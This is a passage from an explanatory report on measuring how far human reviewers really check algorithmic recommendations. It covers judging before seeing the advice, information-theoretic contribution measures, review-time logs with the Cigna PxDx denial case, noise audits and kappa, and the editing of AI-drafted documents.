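| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first seems to have made people less influenced by the AI, whether it was right or wrong, although the difference in the second row could be due to chance. It didn't take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. Those who saw the AI's answer from the start agreed with it more, mainly on findings not critical to the animal's health, which suggests that specialists resist an AI's influence better when more is at stake.

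Fogliato and colleagues also measured the AI's influence with a method an office could use without hiding the AI's output from reviewers. The AI marked a finding with a red triangle if its confidence was at least 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should be similar, so a sudden jump in how often radiologists report them suggests that the triangle swayed the radiologists. Those who saw the AI's output at once reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above, a jump of 28 points. But those who judged first also showed a jump of 15 points, from 25% to 40%. They rarely revised an answer after seeing the triangles, so most of their jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The triangle's effect is therefore probably closer to 13 points, the difference between the two jumps, than to 28. An office that compared flagged and unflagged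 cases without a similar control group could greatly overestimate its reviewers' deference.

Judging first may give less protection to people who are easier to sway. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 members of the public to read witness statements and rate a defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last of three cases, a supposed AI system contradicted the evidence. Of those who judged this case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right at first, but only 43% were right after seeing it. That was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the assessment first and then had to confirm or change it. A second experiment, with 260 people and more cases, also found no significant difference between the two groups once both had seen the assessment.

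Of the 74 people who judged first, only ten ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 gave the right answer and 32 chose "medium". A measure that counted only full acceptance would have missed most of the AI's influence. The same could happen at a benefits office if reviewers who doubted their own correct judgment referred the case to a supervisor.

People who judge a case before seeing an algorithm's prediction may also come closer to relying on the algorithm the right amount, without getting better at spotting its mistakes. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Judging first reduced the loss from relying on the algorithm too much or too little (reliance loss) but slightly increased the loss from failing to tell when to rely on it (discrimination loss).

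The objection is sound, and a weight of advice based on first judgments may understate how much reviewers defer in ordinary work. An office can measure the distortion by asking for a first judgment in a random half of cases and comparing the final decisions in the two halves. If it requires first judgments permanently, the problem largely disappears, because the test conditions are then the ordinary ones. But even these judgments may not be fully independent of the algorithm, because a reviewer who has worked with it for years may have come to reproduce its patterns, as people in the dengue experiment began to do.

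### How much does the person contribute?

Where nobody has recorded first judgments or hidden any recommendations, it is still possible to measure how far final decisions depart from what the algorithm recommended. Douer and Meyer, who developed the ResQu model, do this with information theory. In its simplest form, their measure is

human contribution = *H*(decision given recommendation) / *H*(decision)

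*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The bottom of the fraction is how uncertain someone would be about the final decision if they knew nothing about the case. The top is how uncertain they would still be after learning the recommendation. The reviewers' contribution is 0% if they always accept the recommendation, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if the decision has nothing to do with the recommendation.

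Suppose an algorithm recommends paying half of all claims and refusing the other half, and reviewers override 4% of each. The uncertainty about the decision is 1 bit before anyone sees the recommendation and 0.24 bits afterwards, so the human contribution is 24%. If reviewers overrode 20% of each, it would be 72%. These figures are much higher than the override rates because rare overrides are hard to predict and so carry a lot of information.

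The measure helps assign responsibility. If an agency says its staff make the decisions but their contribution is only 2%, the algorithm determines nearly everything, and it would be hard to justify blaming a reviewer for a typical bad outcome. But staff can review well and still have a low figure, because even an ideal reviewer would seldom depart from the advice of an algorithm that is much more accurate than the people who review it.

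The measure can't separate agreement from deference, because it counts only what a person adds beyond the recommendation. A reviewer who studies every file and reaches the algorithm's answer each time contributes nothing by this definition, just like one who accepts every recommendation without opening a file. The measure also counts any unpredictability as a contribution. Reviewers who override 4% of recommendations at random, as Group B did, would get the same 24% as reviewers who override 4% for good reasons.

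## What do review times and interaction logs reveal?

A reviewer who studies every file can have the same decision record as one who never opens any. Logs from the office's software can often be used to distinguish the two, since they may show when each reviewer opened a file, what they looked at and when they decided. These logs cost little and cover every case, but they are much better evidence that a review didn't happen than that one did.

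### What the software can record

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing times | How long the case was on screen | Whether anyone was reading it, and any work done on paper |
| Documents viewed | Which documents the reviewer opened | Whether they read or understood them |
| Scrolling | How far down a document they went | Which lines they read |
| Searches | What they looked up | What they already knew, or asked a colleague |
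| Order of actions | Whether they saw the evidence before deciding | Whether the evidence affected the decision |
| Written reasons | The grounds they gave | Whether those grounds came before the decision or after it |
| Batch approvals | Which decisions they submitted together | Any reading they did before submitting the batch |
| Reversals | Which decisions someone later changed | Errors that nobody noticed |

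The order of a reviewer's actions can show things that total counts and times can't. If a reviewer refused a claim at 10:02 and first opened the payslips at 10:05, the payslips did not influence the refusal. A log that stored only "three documents, six minutes" would not show this. Similarly, 50 approvals with the same timestamp may follow a morning of careful reading or no reading at all, so an evaluator has to look at what the reviewer did before submitting them.

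### When a review was impossible

The most an evaluator can conclude from review times is that a reviewer can't have read what the decision required. That conclusion requires a minimum reading time, which the office should work out from the material before looking at anyone's results.

Suppose a housing claim can't be decided without a claim form, two payslips and a tenancy agreement, which total 800 words. A fast reader, at 400 words a minute, needs two minutes to read them and perhaps another to open the documents and compare the figures. A reviewer who spent 40 seconds on the case didn't review all of it. The minimum time varies by claim, and one from outside the area might need only a glance at the address. The evaluator should also add up the time from every visit to the file, because a reviewer may have read it on Monday and returned on Tuesday just to record the decision.

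A capacity check applies the same reasoning to a whole day, using only the number of cases and the hours worked. A reviewer who decides 400 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, or 63 if breaks and meetings take up an hour. If a proper review takes at least three minutes, the reviewer can do at most 140 in the remaining seven hours, so at least 260 of the 400 cases didn't get one.

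The check also exposes misleading logs. If those 400 cases each appear to have been open for five minutes, they add up to 33 hours, so the reviewer must have had several open at once. But the evaluator should confirm that one person did the work, because a team may share a login, or a junior colleague may have read the files and prepared the decisions.

### 1.2 seconds per case at Cigna

In 2023 the American newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of conditions for which Cigna would cover that test or treatment. Former employees said that when the two didn't match, doctors signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor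 said 50 denials took ten seconds.

A follow-up article by ProPublica attributes the average to internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. Neither article gives the arithmetic, so it is unclear whether the 1.2 seconds came from recorded clicks or from a standard time for the task. This matters because a standard time may be a target, which is poor evidence of how long anyone actually spent. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her...*, examined Cigna's dashboards from early 2022, which listed a "handle time" for each type of work, such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna said the handle time was the average its doctors took, while former doctors said it was the most they were supposed to take.

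The number of denials provides a check on review time that doesn't depend on the reported average of 1.2 seconds. According to the spreadsheets, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Working 40 eight-hour days and doing nothing else, that doctor would have had about 9.5 seconds per claim, which is eight times the reported average but still far too short to read a medical record. ProPublica cites court testimony that a doctor at another insurer, Aetna, could rule on 10,000 cases a year. Over 230 working days, that is about 11 minutes per case.

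Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. After publication it raised four objections to the article, none of them about the 1.2 seconds. Cigna (2023) then described PxDx as simple software that matches codes and said it was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. It added that PxDx covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the review took place after treatment, and that 94% of the claims were paid automatically. It said medical directors reviewed claims whose codes didn't match.

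The figure is also part of a lawsuit by patients. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) includes it, but only as an allegation, which the court had to assume was true at that stage. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the whole paragraph containing the allegation and gave no alternative figure.

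The workloads strongly support the claim that doctors didn't read patients' records before denying payment, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. If a policy covers a test only for listed diagnoses, software can correctly reject a claim for an unlisted diagnosis instantly. But whether the test was necessary for a particular patient may depend on the patient's records. ProPublica describes a man whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside reviewer eventually read the man's records and found the test justified.

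Appeals like this one can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. But the batches suggest that review offered little protection. A doctor who signs every denial in a batch has an error capture rate of 0, however often the software is wrong.

### Why longer isn't always better

Review times above the minimum are much harder to interpret. An expert may see in one minute what takes a trainee ten, and an easy case needs little time from anyone. Recorded time can also include periods when the reviewer has stopped reading. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person described scrolling through YouTube while an AI coding agent worked in the background.

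Difficult cases create a less obvious problem, because they take longer and their errors are harder to spot. Suppose the benefits office has 200 known errors, and compares short reviews with long ones:

| Errors caught | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Simple files | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Complex files | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All files | 68 of 100 (68%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

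Within each type of file, longer reviews catch more errors. They look worse overall only because most of them were of complex files. The office should therefore compare review times among cases of similar difficulty and check them against decisions that experts have rejudged. It should rate difficulty from the file itself, for example by the number of income sources, because rating it by review time would make the comparison circular.

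Average review times can hide the most important cases. Suppose two reviewers each average six minutes over 100 similar claims. One spends between four and nine minutes on nearly all of them. The other approves 50 in ten seconds each and spends almost 12 minutes on each of the rest. Only the full distribution shows that the second reviewer fell below the three-minute minimum half the time. Separate plots for each type of case and time of day are also useful, because a cluster of very short reviews just before closing may be due more to the queue than to the reviewer.

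Measuring speed without accuracy can also make a careful reviewer look bad. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, told Rucker and Armstrong that managers pressed for faster work while Day was correcting errors in files that nurses had prepared. In one file, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound for a patient whose injury was to the hip. The reporters could reproduce 87% of the dashboard's scores by multiplying each doctor's number of cases by the time allotted and dividing by the hours worked. That formula doesn't account for whether the decisions were right. Cigna replied that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, that their formula might be too, and that it didn't use the dashboard to evaluate doctors' performance. But it also said that managers might use the score to discuss why a doctor's figures were unusual.

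### Do time, clicks or eye movements predict who catches errors?

Dissanayake and colleagues studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They recorded keystrokes, cursor movements and every run of the program. Participants also wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured their heart rate and breathing.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Finding the defect probably caused some of that gap, because participants then had to correct it and test the correction. Similarly, if an office required written reasons for overrides, writing them would lengthen the reviews in which someone caught an error. To see whether longer reading helps reviewers catch more errors, the office should stop timing when the reviewer first marks the recommendation as wrong.

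People spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it, a large gap of 1.29 standard deviations. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement were similar in both cases. A manager who treated inactivity as idleness would therefore have misread these logs. People may have been reading or thinking during the pauses, although they could have spent some of them waiting for the agent to reply.

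Eye movements were an unreliable sign of whether people fixed a defect. Across all the tasks, people's eyes rested on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect (147) than when they missed it (167). But the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rested their eyes on about seven more points per minute in the task where they succeeded. An alarm based on the overall pattern could therefore have flagged these people's better reviews. After adjustment for other factors, including time, the estimated odds ratio for this measure was 1.7 (95% interval 0.9 to 3.2), so it may be unrelated to success. The odds ratio for time was 5.3 (2.5 to 11.4). Heart rate and breathing didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

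The most useful evidence came from what people checked. The researchers read participants' messages and test code to find out how far each of the 71 attempts got:

| Furthest point reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Ran only generic extra checks | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
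| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In more than half of the 43 failures, people finished with generic checks, such as rerunning the example supplied or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should then be zero, but no number of ordinary examples would have done so. People who missed defects were usually confident in their work, perhaps because they had checked something and it had passed.

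Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, yet the share of defects they fixed nearly doubled. They improved mainly by choosing better tests and interpreting the results correctly, which a simple count of checks would not have shown.

These were short programming tasks, so the exact times and percentages won't carry over to benefits claims, but the approach will. When the office plants an error, it can note which document would expose it. Suppose reviewers miss 20 planted income errors, and the log shows that in 12 of those cases they never opened the payslips. The office then has a problem with its review routine. In the other eight, reviewers opened the payslips and still missed the error, so training or a clearer display may help more.

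### When every reason is the same

Repeated wording in written reasons can be a sign of routine approval. Day told Rucker and Armstrong that some Cigna doctors kept up by pasting in denial wording that nurses had prepared, a practice staff called "click and close". Cigna said it was unaware of the term and wouldn't tolerate the behaviour.

Reviewers can have innocent reasons for repeating the same wording. Many claims fail for the same reason, and lawyers may have approved a standard sentence because it is accurate and easy to understand. A reviewer with dyslexia, or one working in a second language, may rely on templates and still read the files closely.

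Experts can distinguish these cases by comparing each refusal's wording with the claimant's file. Suppose 300 refusals say that the claimant's income is above the limit, and experts check 60 of them. If the income is above the limit in all 60, the wording repeats because the office received many similar claims. If the income is below the limit in nine, reviewers approved nine refusals whose stated reason is contradicted by the payslips.

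Varied wording doesn't guarantee careful review either, especially now that software can draft a different explanation for every case. A specific reason can also be a poor one. When Cigna upheld its refusal to pay for the vitamin D test, it explained that the patient had no previously documented deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether the patient had one.

### The cost to the people being watched

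Detailed logs reveal personal information about reviewers. Gaps in activity can show when a reviewer goes to the toilet or prays, and slow reading may point to a disability or illness. Screen recordings also copy claimants' private information into a second system, where more people may be able to see it.

Being measured can be stressful. Cigna shared its dashboard with more than 70 doctors, who could compare their totals with their colleagues'. Day described sleeplessness and depression under the pressure to speed up, and had warned managers that some newer doctors were "quite terrified" of the counting. This is one person's account, and Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee, but an office should expect some staff to react this way. Frightened reviewers may also spoil the data, for instance by leaving files open to reach a minimum time.

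The case for collecting gaze and body measurements at work, the most intrusive kind of monitoring, is very weak. These measurements were the least informative in the coding study, which also excluded anyone who couldn't work comfortably without prescription glasses. That requirement would rule out many people in an ordinary office.

An office can begin with the capacity check, which doesn't require tracking what individuals do on screen. If the workload is plausible, the office can look at review times and document openings for groups of reviewers, and examine detailed logs only for a sample of cases with a known answer. It should tell staff what it records and who can see it, and delete the detailed logs after the evaluation. Before questioning anyone about a review that seems impossibly short, it should check whether the person had already read the file elsewhere and whether the day's caseload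 left time to read it.

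## Would another reviewer have decided the same?

An activity log can show that a reviewer read a claimant's file, but not whether a colleague would have reached the same decision. In a noise audit, several people independently decide the same cases, and the evaluator measures how far their answers differ. The evaluator doesn't need to know the right answers to do this. In an interview with McKinsey, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called such differences system noise, or "unwanted variability within a system of judgments".

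### Bias and three kinds of noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein split the error in numerical judgments into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* explains that noise has three sources. Level noise comes from differences in reviewers' overall severity, pattern noise from their different responses to particular cases, and occasion noise from variation in one person's judgments. The squares of these three add up to the square of the total noise.

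Suppose three reviewers at the benefits office each set a monthly housing payment for the same three claimants:

| | Claimant 1 | Claimant 2 | Claimant 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer X | £310 | £350 | £450 | £370 |
| Reviewer Y | £280 | £440 | £480 | £400 |
| Reviewer Z | £310 | £410 | £570 | £430 |
| Average | £300 | £400 | £500 | £400 |

X's average is £30 below the group's and Z's is £30 above, so level noise² is the average of 900, 0 and 900, which is 600. If the reviewers differed only in severity, X would have awarded £270, £370 and £470. X's real awards differ from these by +£40, −£20 and −£20, so X is strict in general but generous to Claimant 1. Squaring these differences for all nine awards and averaging them gives a pattern noise² of 800. Total noise² is the sum of the two, 1,400, so the noise is about £37.

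If experts then decide that the right awards were £320, £420 and £520, the reviewers were £20 too low on average. Bias² is 400 and the mean squared error is 1,800. Most of the error in this example is noise, which the office could have measured without the experts.

The 800 may include some occasion noise, because each reviewer saw each claimant only once. To measure occasion noise separately, the office would have to disguise some cases and send them back to the same reviewers weeks later. Half the average squared difference between a reviewer's two answers to the same case estimates the square of occasion noise. A real audit would also need many more reviewers and cases, since one odd award can dominate the results in a table this small.

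Managers can spot level noise, the differences in reviewers' average severity, by comparing those averages. But pattern noise, the differences in how reviewers respond to particular cases, may matter more. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, describes a 1974 study in which 50 American judges sentenced identical hypothetical cases. Their sentences varied widely, but little of the variation came from some judges being consistently harsher or more lenient than others. Research described by BI Norwegian Business School (2026) also found that a judge who is stricter in general is often not the stricter one in a given case. Telling a strict reviewer to be more generous would therefore leave much of the noise in place.

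### Noise at an insurer and in a Polish exam

The best-known noise audit took place at an insurance company. According to Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), about 50 underwriters priced policies for the same realistic cases. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two prices by their average. Prices of £800 and £1,400, for example, differ by 55%.

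That was also the median difference between the underwriters, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations*. For claims adjusters, who decide payouts, it was 43%. The 828 senior executives surveyed for the book expected a median variation of only 10% in expert judgments. Kahneman's figures in an interview, as reported in Barnes & Thornburg's *The Noisy Business of the Law and Insurance Claims*, were slightly different, at about 50% for the underwriters and nearly 60% at a second insurer.

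An insurer's pricing errors don't cancel out. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* points out that an insurer loses customers when it charges too much and loses money on claims when it charges too little. Similarly, a benefits office can't make up for wrongly refusing one claimant by overpaying another.

People may take less care over a test case than a real one. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) avoided this problem by using a Polish exam for early-career judges. Each of 232 candidates had 390 minutes to sentence the same defendant from a court file of over 100 pages, and the result affected their careers. Cambridge's Institute of Criminology reports that 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. On those figures, two randomly chosen candidates would pick different types of sentence about 61% of the time. Experienced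 judges might agree more often.

### When only one person decides each case

Most organisations have just one decision per case. If they assign cases at random, they can still work out limits on how often two people would disagree. For people who approve shares *a* and *b* of their cases, Fischman, in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, gives these limits:

|*a* − *b*| ≤ disagreement rate ≤ the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − *a* − *b*

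The range of possible disagreement can be very wide. From 2000 to 2009, Justice Clarence Thomas of the US Supreme Court voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Given only these rates, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They voted on the same cases, so we know they disagreed in 41%.

Fischman applied the method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. Using one court, one year, one nationality and one type of claim made it more likely that judges had comparable cases. One judge granted 2% of claims and another granted 89%. Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed on somewhere between 29% and 52% of cases.

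Such gaps have lasted. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) found that individual judges' asylum denial rates in San Francisco over six years ranged from 1.3% to 91.6%. Some of that gap may reflect different caseloads, because courts now assign certain judges to specialised cases.

Judges with the same approval rate can also disagree about which claimants to approve. Norris studied Canadian refugee appeals, where one judge decides whether a claimant has an arguable case and another then holds the hearing, which provides a check on the first judge's choice. Norris estimated that judges who approved the same share of claimants would disagree on 13% of claimants, and that an equally strict colleague would reject 58% of the average judge's approvals. A later version of *Judicial Errors* put disagreement among all the judges at 17% or more.

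A disagreement rate of 17% is higher than it may sound, because the average approval rate was only 14%. Judges who approved 14% of claimants at random would disagree about 24% of the time.

### Why 93% agreement can be poor

Overrides are usually even rarer than those approvals, so reviewers can agree most of the time by chance. Two reviewers who read nothing and each override 4% of recommendations at random will both accept 92.16% of them and both override 0.16%, so they will agree about 92.3% of the time.

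Cohen's kappa, κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two reviewers each overrode 40 of 1,000 recommendations, they would be expected to agree on about 92.3% of cases by chance. If they agreed on 93%, kappa would be (0.93 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923), or about 0.09, and only five of the recommendations they overrode would be the same.

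Kappa can also mislead when algorithm errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers with Group A's error capture rate (60%) and false override rate (1.05%) check the same cases, and their mistakes are independent. At the office's 5% algorithm error rate, they agree 95.6% of the time and their kappa is 0.43. If a better algorithm cut the error rate to 1%, their agreement would rise to 97.5% but their kappa would fall to 0.21. The reviewers are just as skilled, but a larger share of their overrides are now mistakes, which they seldom make on the same cases. An office should therefore avoid comparing kappas from caseloads with different error rates, and should publish how many recommendations were overridden by both reviewers, one or neither.

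Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, used kappa to audit software instead of people. They ran nine classifiers on three million YouTube comments about American cable news. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was between 0.22 and 0.27 depending on the news channel. Only 0.03% of comments were flagged by all nine classifiers, while about 17.5% were flagged by exactly one. Whether a platform removed a comment in that second group would depend on which classifier it used. Some of this disagreement probably arose because the classifiers were trained on datasets with different definitions of offensive speech.

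The researchers also asked people of different political leanings to judge 2,310 comments, choosing many on which the classifiers had disagreed. Democrats and independents agreed most, with a kappa of only 0.43. Any two political groups agreed with each other more than any group agreed with a classifier.

### Reviewers who all defer agree perfectly

The easiest way to eliminate noise is for everyone to accept the algorithm's recommendation. The table compares pairs of reviewers at the benefits office who behave like Group A, who override at random like Group B, or who accept everything:

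| | Agreement between two reviewers | Kappa for overrides | Wrong decisions by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Group A | 95.6% | 0.43 | 3% |
| Like Group B | 92.3% | 0 | 8.6% |
| Accept everything | 100% | Undefined | 5% |

The reviewers who do nothing are the most consistent, although they make more wrong decisions than Group A. Their kappa for overrides is undefined because observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, which makes the formula 0/0. If the office calculated kappa for the final decisions to pay or refuse, these reviewers would score a perfect 1.

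Deference can also increase the total error. If an algorithm suggested housing payments that were all £50 too low and all three reviewers accepted them, the noise would fall from £37 to zero, but the mean squared error would rise from 1,800 to 2,500. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied, 2025) uses a simulation to study how biased but noiseless advice interacts with noisy human judgment.

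The average of many people's answers can't replace a reference answer, because it includes any bias they share. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* found that language models' sentences in two fictional cases varied less than those of 123 retired judges. The researchers then measured the models' accuracy against the judges' average sentence. If all the judges were too harsh, an equally harsh model would look accurate.

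An office can detect shared deference by hiding the recommendation from a random half of the reviewers in each case, then comparing how much decisions vary within each half and how accurate they are. If decisions vary less among the reviewers who saw the recommendation but are no more accurate, that is a sign of shared deference. Measuring accuracy requires reference answers, but only for the cases in the audit.

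### Does advice make professionals more consistent?

Decisions can become more consistent and more accurate overall but still get worse in some cases. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 images of eardrums to 259 Swedish doctors and medical students. Participants diagnosed each image alone, then again with advice they thought came from an AI system. The researchers had invented the advice and made it wrong for three images.

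| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between participants (kappa) | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy, all images | 64% | 75% |
| Accuracy, 18 images with right advice | 67% | 83% |
| Accuracy, 3 images with wrong advice | 41% | 25% |

When the advice was wrong, participants did worse than if they had guessed among the three possible diagnoses. Participants who had been right on their own then saw wrong advice in 322 instances, and they changed to a wrong diagnosis in 174 of them. The overall figures alone would not have shown this. The exact sizes of the changes are less certain, because everyone saw the images without advice first and only three images came with wrong advice.

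*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mixture with a real AI tool. Eight pathologists examined 115 throat biopsies with and without the tool, in random order and at least two weeks apart. With the tool, average agreement between pairs of pathologists (kappa) rose from 0.62 to 0.74, and they recognised 89% of invasive cancers instead of 83%. But on five occasions, a pathologist missed a cancer with the tool that they recognised without it, and in these cases the tool had marked its confidence as low.

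Agreement rose in several other recent studies too. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, kappa among five clinicians rose from 0.49 to 0.61, and the junior ones became more accurate. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.74. But when most of the radiologists contradicted the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 cases, so a hospital that pressed them to agree with it would have lost those corrections.

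In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, agreement between readers rose from 0.26 to 0.72 with AI assistance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the time they took per image fell from 40 seconds to 23. The AI may have directed them to the right feature, or they may have looked less carefully, and either would improve both agreement and speed.

AI advice doesn't always reduce disagreement between reviewers. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, kappa among six radiologists was 0.58 without AI and 0.57 with it. Each radiologist gave almost identical scores with and without AI, so the advice hardly influenced them. Without AI, pairs with similar experience agreed well, with kappas above 0.8, so most of the disagreement was between experience levels, and shared training might reduce it more than software would.

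These studies all involved medical images, for which experts can usually establish a diagnosis. They are weaker evidence about decisions where officials must weigh hardship or credibility.

### When the rules allow more than one answer

If two reviewers disagree on a yes-or-no case that has one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on 10% of such cases, we can conclude that their average error rate is at least 5%, even without knowing which reviewer was right. This reasoning doesn't apply to cases where the rules allow either decision.

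Fischman used this kind of reasoning to show how much the New York asylum results depend on one's view of the law. If every claim had one correct outcome, judges decided at least 20% of them wrongly. If the law left 20% of claims open, at least 10% of decisions were still wrong. The judges could have made no errors only if the law left at least 84% of claims open.

Some rules make disagreement between reviewers likely. Sunstein (2025), in *Noisy Law*, gives examples such as deciding whether a risk is "unreasonable" or how much money to award for pain and suffering. A benefits office that asks its staff to relieve "serious hardship" might get more consistent awards by giving reviewers a few worked examples with amounts.

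Disagreement over an open question can be harmful. Fischman notes that people need to predict how officials will apply the law, and that treating similar people differently may itself be unjust. Some variation in difficult cases also isn't a legitimate use of discretion. Norris found that Canadian judges became more consistent with experience, and that new judges were less consistent when busy, which suggests that some of their disagreements were mistakes.

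Evaluators can also test for arbitrary influences on discretionary decisions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, did this with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two equally accurate models that disagreed about which tenth of the ranking over 70% of applicants belonged in, and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw. Showing officers the more favourable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission, so the officers weren't passing on the models' arbitrary differences. Two officers might still have disagreed about the same applicant.

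Before a noise audit, the benefits office should ask experts to mark which cases the rules settle. It should then report the audit's results for those cases separately from the rest. If reviewers disagree on a case the rules settle, the office should look for gaps in training or guidance. If they disagree on a case the rules leave open, it should compare their written reasons. Two reviewers may weigh a claimant's disability differently and both be within the rules, but a reviewer who never noticed the disability has made a mistake.

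## What do edits to AI drafts show?

Many reviewers now correct AI-written text, such as police reports or replies to patients. A yes-or-no recommendation is right or wrong as a whole, but a draft can contain many errors, and a reviewer may fix only some of them. A draft can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. If a medical note doesn't mention an allergy, there are no words to correct. Sorin and Klang (2026) warn in *AI Scribe Safety* that clinicians' review therefore can't catch every omission.

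Software can count the words a reviewer changed. To find out whether the changes removed the errors, an evaluator has to compare the draft and the final version with a source, such as a recording of the consultation.

### Five measures

- The share of drafts changed is the number with at least one edit, divided by the number reviewed. It is the closest equivalent of the override rate.
- The edit rate is the edit distance divided by the length of the text. Edit distance is the smallest number of words someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version.
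- The share of errors corrected is the number of draft errors that reviewers fixed, divided by the number in the drafts. This is *h* applied to single errors instead of whole recommendations.
- The share of documents with a retained error is the number of final documents that still contain at least one error from the draft, divided by all the documents.
- Errors added are mistakes in the final version that were not in the draft.

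Edit rates depend on whether edits are divided by the length of the draft or of the final text. If a doctor cuts a 400-word draft note to 100 words, the 300 deleted words are 75% of the draft's length but 300% of the final note's.

Errors that reviewers miss also add up in long documents. If a reviewer has an 80% chance of fixing each error, a draft with one error has a 20% chance of keeping it, and a draft with five has a 67% chance of keeping at least one (1 − 0.8⁵).

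Suppose two doctors review the same 200-word letter to a patient. The draft gives a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg and misspells the patient's surname. Doctor A rewrites much of the letter in a warmer tone and corrects the surname, but types the wrong date for the next appointment. Doctor B changes only "50" to "5".

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 80 | 1 |
| Edit rate (of draft length) | 40% | 0.5% |
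| Draft errors corrected | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Error retained | Wrong dose | Misspelled surname |
| Error added | Wrong date | None |

The edit rate makes Doctor A look far more careful than the other doctor, but the error left in A's letter could lead the patient to take ten times the right dose. Each doctor corrected one of two errors, so the error counts are the same. An evaluator needs to rate the severity of each error to see how much worse A's letter is.

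### Editing the message and keeping the error

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation. Four drafts contained serious errors:

- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
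- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The average doctor missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors.

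Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the erroneous drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that tracked only how many drafts were edited would have recorded edits to more than half of these messages, although at most 35% of the doctors corrected each error.

The study tested doctors on only four errors, and a different four could have given a very different result. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so nobody knows how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing from scratch. Newer models may make such mistakes less often, but that wouldn't necessarily make doctors better at catching them. The researchers suggest that seeing mostly good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant, and 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI.

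### Which drafts do clinicians use?

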